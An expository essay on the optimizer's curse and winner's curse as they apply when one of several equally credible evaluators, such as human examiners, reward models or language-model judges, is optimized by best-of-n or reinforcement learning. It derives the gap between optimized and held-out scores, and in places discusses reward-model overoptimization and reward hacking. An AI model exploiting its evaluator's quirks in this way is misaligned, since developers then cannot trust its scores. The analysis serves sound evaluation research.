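# The optimizer's curse when one of several equally credible evaluators is optimized

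## Evaluators, scores and selection: the background

An evaluator is anything that scores outputs, such as a teacher marking essays or a program rating a chatbot's answers. To choose an output, people produce a number of candidates, or have a machine search for them, and keep the one the evaluator scores highest. Often more than one evaluator could do the job and they are equally credible, meaning that the available evidence gives no reason to trust one over another.

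Suppose that only one of several equally credible evaluators gets to decide. The argument is that a strong search for whatever this evaluator scores highest will tend to end on something that it happens to favour and the others rate lower. A bolder version adds that the evaluators disagree most about optimized outputs. Both versions are related to the winner's curse, which Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* describes as the tendency of an auction's winner to be someone who estimated too high, and to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to be worth less than its estimate. Those two curses compare an estimate with a true value, whereas this argument compares one evaluator's score with another's.

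### Examiners, reward models and judges

Human examiners are the oldest evaluators of this kind, and they differ even after good training. *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't …yet* (2019), a summary by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, estimates that a candidate's average chance of getting the grade the principal examiner would have given is about 0.96 in mathematics, but only 0.55 to 0.6 in history, English language and English literature. Ofqual calls the principal examiner's grade "definitive" because of the examiner's rank. Its technical report *Marking consistency metrics* explains that exam boards ordinarily use the word for the mark that senior examiners give. If some examiners give an essay 7 and others 8, Ofqual sees no good case for calling the 8 an error. It still doesn't treat every mark as acceptable, and it expects exam boards to narrow the range.

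In an 1888 example quoted in Newton's *Recognising the error of our ways*, the economist Francis Edgeworth described one examiner giving a piece of Latin prose 20 marks out of 30, where another might give it 19 or 21. Edgeworth proposed treating the mark that the greatest number of equally competent judges settle on as the piece's true value. He returned to the subject in *Problems in Probabilities*, where he examined how far the results of a competitive examination depend on which of several equally competent examiners happens to do the marking. Scientific peer review also depends on who does the reviewing. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) drew on reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that independent reviewers agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

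A reward model is an evaluator that somebody has built. It is a neural network, usually a language model with a small extra part that puts out a single number, and developers train it to predict which of two answers people prefer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out the usual method. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the better one. The network gives the two answers scores r₁ and r₂, and a fixed formula turns the difference into a probability that a person would choose the first:

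P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. A score of 3 from two different reward models therefore need not mean the same thing unless both models use a common scale. In *Helping or Herding?*, a Google study of what happens when developers optimize against reward models, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by adding a training term that pulls the two scores of each pair toward a sum of zero.

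A language-model judge needs no such training, although some developers train models specifically for judging. It is a general language model that receives written instructions and one or more answers, and returns a verdict or a score. The instructions typically include criteria such as correctness, relevance and coherence, according to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026). That paper credits Zheng and colleagues (2023) with studying such judges systematically and showing that capable ones can evaluate at scale but have systematic biases. The prompt from that early work, which Lambert reprints, instructs the judge to compare two assistants' answers impartially, to avoid favouring the longer answer or the one that comes first, and to choose one assistant or declare a tie. For present purposes, the same model with rewritten criteria counts as a new evaluator.

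### Two ways of selecting by score

The simpler way is best-of-n. A language model draws n candidate answers to one question, the evaluator scores each of them, and the user sees only the top one. The model doesn't change. Lambert notes that the more expensive tiers of chat products often use related techniques, using extra computation on a single query. The number n is a natural measure of optimization strength, meaning how strongly the search selects for a high score. The evaluator's quirks have more room to affect the choice with sixty-four candidates than with two.

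Judges are less accurate at picking the best of several candidates than their record on single pairs would suggest. *Time to REFLECT*, a 2026 study of language-model judges for research agents, reports a clear drop in accuracy when the judge had to find a verified piece of work among four to seven flawed alternatives instead of scoring it against just one. Any imperfect evaluator should show some drop, because each added alternative is another chance for a scoring error to put flawed work first.

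Reinforcement learning against a score changes the language model instead. The model writes answers, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats, often over thousands of batches. By the end, the model produces the sort of answer that the evaluator scores highly, so nobody needs to compare candidates.

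Developers usually limit this process by subtracting from the score a penalty proportional to the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from the starting model. The divergence measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and it is zero when the two are identical. Researchers can also use it to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. For best-of-n, Eisenstein and colleagues give log n − (n − 1)/n as an upper bound on the divergence, which is about 1.8 for sixteen candidates and 3.2 for sixty-four. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning typically moves much further from the starting model than best-of-n does. A large divergence does not prove damage, because a model can also move a long way toward better answers.

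In either procedure, the optimized evaluator is the one whose score decides which output the search chooses or reinforces. A held-out evaluator scores the chosen outputs but plays no part in choosing them. Current research on language models routinely uses this arrangement. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used judges of 3 and 20 billion parameters in training and a judge of 120 billion parameters only for evaluation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used the same large model as its "gold-standard" judge, with training judges as small as 1.7 billion parameters. In both cases the held-out evaluator is clearly stronger, so readers will trust it when the two scores disagree.

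That option is not available when the evaluators are equally credible. The closest example in these experiments is the set of reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues built. They trained twenty-five for each task and model size, with the same design and task data, varying only the random seeds used during training. On the task of judging summaries of Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter versions predicted people's choices with an average accuracy of 71.4%, and the standard deviation across the twenty-five was 0.8 points. On that evidence, there was almost no reason to prefer one over another. Yet when one of them picked the best of n outputs, it scored its own picks higher than the others did.

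### Five essays and three examiners

A small invented example illustrates the whole mechanism. Three examiners, A, B and C, mark the same five essays out of 12. They have the same training and experience, and nobody has a reason to prefer one over the others.

| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
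| 5 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Average | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

All three evaluators give an average mark of 5.4, so none of them is more lenient than the others. Their marks are also correlated, at 0.57 between A and B, 0.67 between B and C, and 0.74 between A and C. This level of agreement is respectable for essay marking.

Suppose a single examiner awards a prize to the essay they marked highest. A would choose essay 3, with a mark of 9. B gave that essay 5 and C gave it 6, so A's mark is 3.5 above their average. B would choose essay 4, with a mark of 10, which is 4 above the 6 that A and C each gave it. C would choose essay 5, with a mark of 11, which is 4 above the 7 that A and B each gave it. The three examiners are equally credible, but each picks a different winner and marks it higher than the other two do.

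The cross-evaluator gap is the optimized evaluator's score of an output minus a held-out evaluator's score of the same output, on a common scale. With two held-out examiners, as here, we subtract the average of their marks. A's gap of 3.5 arises because we selected the essay to which A gave the highest mark, not because A marks too high in general. A's gaps on the five essays, in order, are 1, −0.5, 3.5, −2 and −2. These add up to zero, so on average A is exactly as generous as the other two.

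Splitting each mark into two parts shows why. The shared component is what all the examiners have in common about an essay. For example, they all put essay 1 at the bottom and essay 2 just above it. The average of the three marks is a rough estimate of this component, and for essays 1 to 5 it is 1.3, 3.3, 6.7, 7.3 and 8.3. The idiosyncratic component is the rest of the mark, which is peculiar to one examiner. For A's mark on essay 3, it is 9 minus 6.7, or about 2.3. An essay can reach the top of A's list because all the examiners think well of it or because A in particular does, and usually both are partly true of the winner. When B and C mark the winner, they confirm only the shared component.

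B and C together give essay 3, A's choice, an average of 5.5, slightly above their overall average of 5.4. The held-out examiners give B's choice 6 and C's choice 7. Selecting by one examiner's marks therefore does find essays that the other examiners consider better than usual. However, they rate these essays lower than the winning mark suggests, and they rate A's choice barely above average.

Psychologists who study first impressions can measure the shared and idiosyncratic parts of people's ratings. In *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, Lavan and Sutherland (2024) had listeners rate short voice recordings twice each on a scale from 1 to 9. The repetition let them divide the variation in the ratings into four parts. The shared contribution came from differences between the voices, some of which sounded friendlier to listeners in general. The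 idiosyncratic contribution came from particular listeners consistently favoring particular voices. A third part came from differences in listeners' overall level of rating, which could reflect more favorable impressions or a habit of using the upper end of the scale. The rest was inconsistency. The shared contribution was larger than the idiosyncratic one for gender, age and health, but the two were about equal for traits such as trustworthiness and friendliness.

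The examiner table is not detailed enough for such a fine division. All the averages are equal, which rules out differences in leniency, but each examiner marked each essay only once. A's extra 2.3 marks for essay 3 could reflect a stable preference for that style of argument, or A may have been in a good mood when marking it. The idiosyncratic component, as the term is used here, includes both. The distinction matters in practice because a second marking by A would tend to reduce the effect of mood but not the effect of a stable preference.

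The shared component is similarly ambiguous. It may be quality, but it may also be an error that all three examiners make, for instance if they all learned to reward length. The gap between A's and B's marks doesn't show which, because subtracting B's mark for an essay from A's cancels the shared component and leaves only the difference between their idiosyncratic components.

The example also doesn't require knowing an essay's true merit. If A's marks are exactly right, then essay 3 deserved its prize and B and C underrated it, but the gap is still 3.5. The gap is also 3.5 if B's marks are right, or if essays have no true merit beyond what competent readers judge them to have.

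The numbers in the table are illustrative, but a large conference has supplied real ones. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organizers of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, sent 882 submitted papers to two separate committees, with reviewers split between them at random. The committees reached different decisions on 23.0% of the papers. Random acceptance at the same rate would have produced 35.1%, so they agreed considerably more often than chance would predict. Even so, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Disagreement was greatest among the most highly rated papers. One committee nominated 25 papers as "spotlights", a distinction above ordinary acceptance, and the other committee rejected 13 of them. The other committee nominated 23, and the first rejected 13 of those. If the conference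 had taken only spotlights and the still rarer oral presentations, the committees would have chosen 29 and 25 papers and agreed on three.

Those are small numbers, and some authors put more effort into answering the reviewers of whichever copy had the better scores, which probably inflated the disagreement. Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked committee members to look at the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the responses, members called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

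## The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse

Decision analysts and oil engineers noticed decades ago that an estimate tends to be too high when it is selected for being the highest. The decision analysts considered a company choosing among many projects, with one estimate of each. The oil engineers considered an auction for a single lease, with many estimates of its value, one from each bidder's geologists. The claim about equally credible evaluators draws on both cases, but more on the first.

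### Many options, one estimate of each

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the first effect and defined it precisely. A decision maker has n options with true values μ₁ to μₙ, which are the values that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. The decision maker's more limited analysis produces estimates V₁ to Vₙ. Suppose these estimates are unbiased, so that for any given true values each estimate is right on average. The decision maker takes the option with the highest estimate, option k. The optimizer's curse is that the expected disappointment, the average of V_k − μ_k, is never negative and is usually positive.

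The proof needs only two comparisons, which Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let m be the option that is truly best. V_k is at least as large as V_m, because k has the highest estimate. And μ_k is no larger than μ_m, because m is the best option. Together these give

V_k − μ_k ≥ V_m − μ_m

The right-hand side averages zero because the true values alone determine which option is m, so V_m is an unbiased estimate. The left-hand side must therefore average zero or more. The same reasoning doesn't apply to V_k, because the estimates themselves determine which option is k, and overestimating an option makes it more likely to be chosen. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) goes through the same proof and adds that, if one option is strictly best, the average disappointment is exactly zero only when the estimates always put that option first.

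Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, all worth exactly zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The expected disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. For thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in lukeprog's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The decision maker has not chosen badly, since no option was better than another. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, likewise says that the problem with decisions in general is overvaluing the chosen option, which may still be the best one available.

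Options of equal value are the worst case. When one option is clearly better than the rest, it often wins on merit, and its estimate needs less luck to come first. Smith and Winkler spaced three true values evenly and simulated the result, but their simulation contained an error. The correction they issued in February 2007 gives considerably larger disappointments:

| Distance between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment as published in 2006 | Corrected figure | Chance of choosing the best option |
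|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The old figures still circulate, and Ben-Haim's notes reprint them. The difference matters most in the second row, because an analyst there picks the right option nearly three times out of four and still overestimates its value by more than half a standard deviation.

These figures assume that errors are independent across options, but often they aren't. A study of several ways to develop one oil field may use a single figure for the amount of oil in the ground, and if that figure is too high, so is every estimate. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two options of equal value, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker will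 choose it. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and the average disappointment is zero. An examiner whose good mood adds a mark to every essay makes matching errors, which raise the winning mark but don't affect which essay wins.

Economists had described the effect before it had a name. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, credits Brown (1974) with noting that estimates for the projects a company adopts will look over-optimistic, because the company doesn't adopt projects with low estimates. The phrase "postdecision surprise", which Smith and Winkler use for the difference between an option's actual and estimated value, comes from Harrison and March (1984). People who work with forecasts tend to explain the surprise differently. Rasmusen cites a survey of financial officers at large American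 companies in which 80% thought that project proposals overstated revenue. More than a third attributed this to intent, and about as many to inexperience. Both explanations may well be true, but selection would make the forecasts for adopted projects too high even if every forecaster were honest and competent.

### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision maker would have expected before seeing it. In Bayesian terms, the decision maker starts from a prior distribution of true values, updates it with the estimates, and ranks the options by the resulting averages, called posterior means. If true values and errors are both normally distributed and independent, the calculation is short:

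expected value = average option + w × (estimate − average option)

w = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

The formula shrinks the estimate toward the average. The weight w measures how reliable the estimate is, and the formula shrinks less reliable estimates more.

In an example from Rasmusen, a manager considers replacing a policy known to be worth 100. New policies are worth 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and the errors in the staff's estimates also have a standard deviation of 15. The two variances are equal, so w is one half. If the staff estimate that a new policy is worth 110, its expected value is 90 + ½ × 20, or 100. On average, such a policy is no better than the existing one, even though its estimate is 10% higher. If the errors had a standard deviation of 5, the expected value would be 108. If they had a standard deviation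 of 40, it would be about 92.5, and the manager should keep the old policy.

Rasmusen also considers a second measurement of the same policy, with an independent error. It would probably be below 110, and on these figures it would average 100. If another analyst of equal skill made it, the expected drop of 10 would be a cross-evaluator gap, even though neither analyst had done anything wrong.

The remedy works because a posterior mean is the average true value given the estimates. The decision maker needs this average because they know the estimates when choosing, but not the true values. Unbiasedness instead concerns the average estimate for given true values. The posterior mean already takes account of every estimate, including the fact that one of them is the highest, so choosing the option with the largest posterior mean brings no disappointment on average.

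When all the estimates are equally reliable and the options come from the same pool, shrinkage lowers the winner's estimate but does not change the ranking. When reliability varies, shrinkage can change the choice. A reader's comment under lukeprog's post gives an example with ten boxes of coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine have errors made by subtracting one roll of a twenty-sided die from another, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box marked 60 has the highest label, but the nine labels average 48.6 and vary hardly more than they would from the dice alone, so nearly all the variation is probably noise. Shrinkage lowers the 60 to about 49, which makes the exact box the best choice. It did hold the most coins, since the other nine held 45 each.

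The weak point is the prior. Ben-Haim asks where the decision maker would get these probability distributions, and prefers choosing the option most certain to meet a minimum requirement even if the estimates are badly off. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that the guarantee of no disappointment holds only if the prior matches the process that generated the values. People's priors are generally too wide, so they shrink the estimates too little and some disappointment remains. Smith and Winkler partly address this by letting the estimates inform the prior, as the average of the nine labels did for the boxes.

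### One item, many estimates

The idea of the winner's curse comes from the oil industry. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, described it in 1971 in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the company wanted to avoid repeating a sale in which it had won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years.

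Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, gives a now-standard account. Several companies bid for the drilling rights to one tract, which is worth the same to all of them. Economists call this a common value auction. Nobody knows the tract's value, and each company relies on an unbiased estimate from its own experts. Companies with high estimates tend to bid more, so the winner is likely to be the company whose experts guessed highest. Thaler distinguishes two forms of the curse. In the harsher form, the winning bid exceeds the tract's value and the winner loses money. In the milder form, the tract is worth less than the winner's experts estimated, but the winner may still make a profit. The milder form is closer to the optimizer's curse because it compares the tract's value with an estimate instead of a price.

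A company's estimates can be right on average across all the tracts it bids on and still be too high on the tracts it wins. Capen, Clapp and Campbell hypothesized this. The 1975 paper *On Competitive Bidding* built a model to examine their hypothesis and found that it held much more generally than they had supposed.

An experiment in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) shows how strong the effect can be. As Thaler recounts, Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students in Boston. Each jar was worth $8, but the students' estimates averaged only $5.13. Even though the students underestimated the value on average, the winning bids over 48 auctions averaged $10.01, an average loss of $2.01 for the winners.

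Evidence from real leases points the same way but is harder to interpret. In the 1969 sale of tracts on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Thaler grants that these figures don't prove that anyone was irrational. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen calculated that buyers lost an average of $192,128 per lease, in present value, on 1,223 leases issued in the Gulf of Mexico between 1954 and 1969, and that 62% of the leases were dry. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau analysed the same sales with a lower discount rate and other different assumptions, and found that companies would have made a profit. But they also calculated that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by cutting all their bids, if the others hadn't changed theirs. These data therefore give better support for winners earning less than they expected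 than for winners losing money.

A rational bidder avoids the curse by working out what the tract is worth given both the company's own estimate and the fact that every rival bid less. Winning is evidence that the estimate is too high. This evidence is stronger when there are more rivals, because being the highest of fifty takes more luck than being the highest of three. Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote that a company should feel "ill" after winning a tract against 50 others.

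If the errors are normal and independent, and nobody has prior information about the tract, the textbook chapter *The Winner's Curse and Linkage* sets the correction equal to the expected gap between the highest estimate and the average of the estimates. This gives the same numbers as in Smith and Winkler's example. Suppose a company's experts value a tract at $100 million, with a standard error of $20 million. The company should subtract 0.85 standard errors, or $17 million, if it has two rivals, and 1.54 standard errors, or about $31 million, if it has nine. It should then bid below the corrected figure to leave itself a profit.

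More rivals also have the opposite effect, since a company must bid more aggressively to beat them. In laboratory auctions run by Kagel and Levin, which Thaler reviews, the need for caution was the stronger effect in theory, so the optimal bid fell as the group grew. Participants instead bid more aggressively in larger groups. Groups of three to five typically made about 65% of the predicted profit, while groups of six or seven lost $0.88 per auction, compared with a predicted profit of $4.68.

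Shrinkage and the bidder's correction both allow for selection, but they use different information. Rasmusen's formula doesn't include the number of options. An estimate of 110 shrinks to 100 whether the manager looked at two policies or two hundred, because the estimates of other policies contain no information about this one. A manager who doesn't shrink is still more disappointed after a longer search, because it turns up higher estimates. The bidder's correction does depend on the number of rivals, because their estimates concern the same tract and the bidder can't see them.

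### Rows and columns

Both curses fit on a grid like the table of examiners' marks, with a row for each option and a column for each evaluator. The optimizer's curse comes from selecting the highest of one evaluator's scores, down a column, and the winner's curse comes from selecting the highest score for one option, across a row. The claim about equally credible evaluators concerns selecting the option with the highest score in one column and then looking across its row at the other evaluators' scores.

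| | Selected score | Compared with | Grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer's curse | Highest in one column | True value of the option | Number of options |
| Winner's curse | Highest in one row | True value of the item | Number of evaluators |
| Claim about equally credible evaluators | Highest in one column | Other scores in the same row | Number of options |

The first half of the claim is therefore the standard optimizer's curse. A's score for the option it ranks first is an outlier, even if A is unbiased on average across all the options.

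*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives the missing step for the second half. Suppose each option has two unbiased estimates, A and B, with independent errors. Someone chooses the option with the highest A and then looks up its B. That B estimate is right on average, because B's errors did not affect the choice. The average gap between the chosen option's A and B scores therefore equals the average disappointment from choosing by A. With the three worthless options, the winning A score averages 0.85 and the same option's B score averages 0, so the average gap is 0.85. If A and B share some of their errors, B repeats part of A's overestimate, and the gap is smaller than the disappointment.

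Machine-learning researchers rely on this arrangement when they choose a model on one set of data and measure its accuracy on another. Van Hasselt built it into a learning algorithm called Double Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning uses one set of estimates both to pick the best next action and to value it, which makes the values too high. Double Q-learning keeps two sets and uses one to pick the action and the other to value it.

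Economics has a close precedent for the claim, in which the evaluators differ in their beliefs rather than their measurements. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, considers rational agents who have different priors. An agent who picks the action that seems most likely to succeed is more likely to overestimate that action's chances than to underestimate them. The agents also believe disproportionately often that they will outperform others. Both biases arise because the agents' beliefs differ and each agent chooses based on their own.

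Less of the winner's curse carries over. In an auction, the winning bidder's estimate is the highest in its row by construction, or nearly so, whereas A's score of A's choice need not be. B may score the same option even higher, so the gap can be negative in a single case and is positive only on average. Held-out evaluators also do not bid against A, and A wins nothing by outscoring them. Adding a tenth held-out evaluator makes the average of the others a more stable benchmark but does not make A's score more extreme, so the table lists only the number of options for the claim. A therefore does not need a correction that grows with the number of evaluators. A can usefully shrink its score of the chosen option and predict that B's score will be closer to average.

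An oil tract also has a value that drilling eventually reveals, at least roughly. Smith and Winkler's true values are harder to observe, because they are defined by an unlimited analysis that nobody carries out. The gap between evaluators can exist without either kind of value, as with the examiners' essays.

The two curses combine when somebody chooses the evaluator as well as the option. A developer with several judges might look at all their scores and advertise the highest, naming the judge who gave it. Suppose there are five options and two evaluators, all the options are worth zero, and all ten scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1. If A is the optimized evaluator, A's winning score averages 1.16 and B's score of the same option averages 0. If the developer instead cites the highest of the ten scores, it averages 1.54. Since all ten scores together average zero, the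 other nine then average −0.17, and so does the other evaluator's score of the advertised option. The gap between the two evaluators' scores of the winning option therefore grows from 1.16 to 1.71. The evaluator whom the developer passed over is no longer properly held out, because a higher score from that evaluator would have changed the citation. A reader who sees only the advertised score can't tell how many judges or options the developer went through.

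## The argument in premises and the size of the gap

The claim about equally credible evaluators breaks down into three premises and three conclusions. The premises are:

1. The evaluators are equally credible.
2. Their scores of the candidate outputs are positively but imperfectly correlated.
3. One evaluator's score alone decides which of many candidates wins.

The conclusions are:

- Conclusion A: on average, the chosen output scores higher with the optimized evaluator than with the others.
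- Conclusion B: this gap grows with optimization strength.
- Conclusion C: the chosen outputs are those on which the evaluators disagree most.

Conclusion A follows from little more than symmetry. Conclusion B also needs a mild assumption about how the scores are distributed. Conclusion C can be false unless we add a fourth premise about how often the evaluators make very large errors.

### Why there is a gap at all

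Call two of the evaluators X and Y. Suppose X would choose candidate k from the pool and Y would choose candidate l, which may or may not be the same one. Because k is X's favourite, X scores it at least as highly as l:

X(k) ≥ X(l)

Premise 1 supplies the next step. If nothing in the evidence distinguishes the two evaluators, swapping their names should not change what anyone expects. The score we expect X to give Y's favourite is then the same as the score we expect Y to give X's favourite. So X(l) and Y(k) have the same average, and

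average of X(k) ≥ average of Y(k)

This is conclusion A. The two sides are equal only if X always scores Y's favourite as highly as its own, which in practice means X and Y always agree on the winner. The proof doesn't use a true value or require a bell curve or unrelated candidates. One evaluator may be more lenient than the other, but if nobody knows which, the leniency is as likely to narrow the gap as to widen it.

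The three examiners from the earlier example fit this pattern. They gave their own choices 9, 10 and 11, an average of 10, and gave one another's choices 6, 7, 5, 7, 6 and 6, an average of about 6.2. The average gap is about 3.8 marks.

By the same symmetry, we expect Y to score its own favourite as highly as X scores X's favourite. The expected gap therefore also equals the expected difference between Y's score for its own favourite and Y's score for X's favourite. In the examiners' case, if one lets a colleague award the prize, the first examiner's mark for the winner will be on average 3.8 lower than the mark for their own favourite.

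How often two evaluators agree on the winner depends on the size of the pool as well as on their correlation. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* reports simulations with normally distributed scores, in which two evaluators need a correlation of about 0.78 for an even chance of agreeing on the best of ten candidates, and about 0.91 for the best of a hundred. But the average score Y gives X's choice keeps rising as the pool grows, so two evaluators can score each other's choices highly even if they rarely pick the same winner.

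### How large the gap is

Symmetry implies that there is a gap but doesn't determine its size. To calculate the size, we assume that the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). We put both evaluators on a common scale by subtracting each one's average score and dividing by its standard deviation, so a score of 2 means two standard deviations above the average candidate. The calculation also uses the correlation between the two evaluators' scores, written ρ (rho).

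If X gives a candidate the score x, Y's score for it averages ρx. With a correlation of ρ = 0.8, candidates that get 2 from X get 1.6 from Y on average. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of results that are extreme on one measurement to be less extreme on another. The student who comes top in one exam usually does slightly worse in the next, because coming top took some luck as well as ability.

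Regression to the mean also occurs at the bottom of the scale. Candidates that get −2 from X get −1.6 from Y on average, so Y scores X's lowest-rated outputs higher than X does. If we had sorted the candidates by Y's scores instead, Y's scores would look more extreme than X's.

Now let X choose the best of n candidates. Write m for the average value of the highest of n normal scores. The winner gets m from X on average and ρm from Y, so

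gap = m − ρm = (1 − ρ)m

The statisticians David and Galambos proved the general version of this result. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020), a paper on fast search methods, restates it and uses the technical term "concomitant" for the second score of an item selected on its first. Values of m are easy to find. A university table, *Expected values of normal order statistics*, gives 1.54 for the best of ten, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.51 for a hundred and about 3.85 for ten thousand. With ρ = 0.8, the results are:

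| Candidates compared | Optimized evaluator's score | Held-out evaluator's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.08 | 0.77 |

The formula also shows that, on average, the shared component contributes ρm to the winning score and X's idiosyncratic component contributes (1 − ρ)m. At a correlation of 0.8, four fifths of the winner's lead over the average candidate comes from the shared component and also appears in the held-out evaluator's score, while the other fifth is specific to X.

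The gap grows as the correlation falls. For the best of a hundred, it is 0.25 at a correlation of 0.9 and 1.25 at a correlation of 0.5, where the held-out evaluator's score is only half of the winning score. If the correlation were zero, the held-out evaluator would rate X's favourite no better than average. Premise 2 specifies a positive but imperfect correlation because a perfect one would remove the gap, and without a positive one the search would find nothing that the other evaluators value.

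### How fast it grows

Conclusion B follows from the formula, since m rises with the number of candidates while 1 − ρ stays fixed. But m rises slowly. Its upper bound, √(2 ln n), describes its growth for very large n but is much too high for small n, giving 2.15 instead of 1.54 for ten candidates. Increasing the pool from ten to a hundred candidates adds 0.19 to the gap, and increasing it from a hundred to ten thousand adds another 0.27. Doubling the gap from 0.50, its value at a hundred candidates, would take more than two million candidates.

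Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a related limit on how far an evaluator's score exceeds true quality. If the evaluator's error is no more prone to extremes than a normal variable with variance v, the highest-scoring of K candidates is overrated by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any constant leniency. In their 120 simulated settings with normal errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of this limit. One reason is that √(2 ln K) is too high for pools as small as theirs, which had at most 32 candidates. The other is that the limit also holds for a search that selects purely on error, while selection in the simulations depended partly on real differences in quality.

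Conclusion B holds whenever a higher score from X goes with a larger expected gap, even without the bell curve, because a longer search raises the winning score. The clearest exception is a scale with a maximum mark. Once an examiner marking out of 12 has given an essay 12, reading another thousand essays can't raise the winning mark, and the gap stops growing. A language-model judge that gives whole marks from 1 to 10 may reach that point after a few answers.

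Reinforcement learning has no sample count n, but the optimized evaluator's own score can take its place. If training has raised X's average score to x, and the old correlation still holds, the gap is (1 − ρ)x. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that this score was a better basis than KL divergence for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence for the same effect, but the two methods looked fairly similar when plotted against the score they were optimizing.

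### What the correlation and the scale have to be

The formula's accuracy depends on ρ, which should be measured among candidates for the same prompt. Across different prompts, evaluators can agree strongly just because some questions are easy and get good answers, but that doesn't help anyone choose among a hundred answers to one question. Afrin and Shihab describe an audit by Landesberg (2026) of 5,000 prompts with four answers each, in which the correlation across all the prompts badly overstated how useful a judge was for picking among the four. A developer who used a correlation across prompts as ρ would expect too small a gap.

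The common scale also hides an assumption. Suppose that X makes no errors at all and that Y's scores are X's scores plus random noise. On the original scale the noise averages zero whatever X's score is, so Y's score of X's favourite averages exactly what X gave it. There is no gap. On the original scale, with equal averages, the general formula is

gap = (σ_X − ρσ_Y) × m

where σ_X and σ_Y are the standard deviations of the two evaluators' scores. With ρ = 0.8, the gap disappears if Y's scores spread 1.25 times as widely as X's, and beyond that it is negative.

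Premise 1 rules this case out. If evaluators measure the same thing with errors of the same size, their scores have the same spread, and the general formula reduces to the simple one. If the evaluators differ in reliability, dividing each one's scores by its own standard deviation compresses the noisier scores and creates a gap even when X is perfect. A gap between standardized scores is therefore not evidence that the optimized evaluator is the worse of the two.

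The gap also doesn't show that the search did any harm. In the table, the held-out evaluator's score rises from 1.23 to 3.08 while the gap more than doubles. On average, Y would score its own top candidate out of a hundred at 2.51 and X's top candidate out of ten thousand at 3.08. So even by Y's scores, the longer search using X is better than the shorter search using Y. Finding out whether optimization is doing harm requires checking whether the held-out score falls as the search gets stronger.

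### The optimized evaluator as the lone outlier

Suppose a third evaluator, Z, is also held out and has the same correlation of 0.8 with each of the others. Y and Z both give the candidate that X scores highest an average score of ρm, so the average difference between their scores is zero. The standard deviation of that difference is √(2(1 − ρ)), or 0.63. It is the same for a candidate picked at random, so selection by X does not make Y and Z differ more than usual.

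The difference between Y's score and Z's depends only on their idiosyncratic components, neither of which affected the choice, so any disagreement the search adds must involve X. This holds for any error distribution, as long as the idiosyncratic components are independent of one another and of the shared component.

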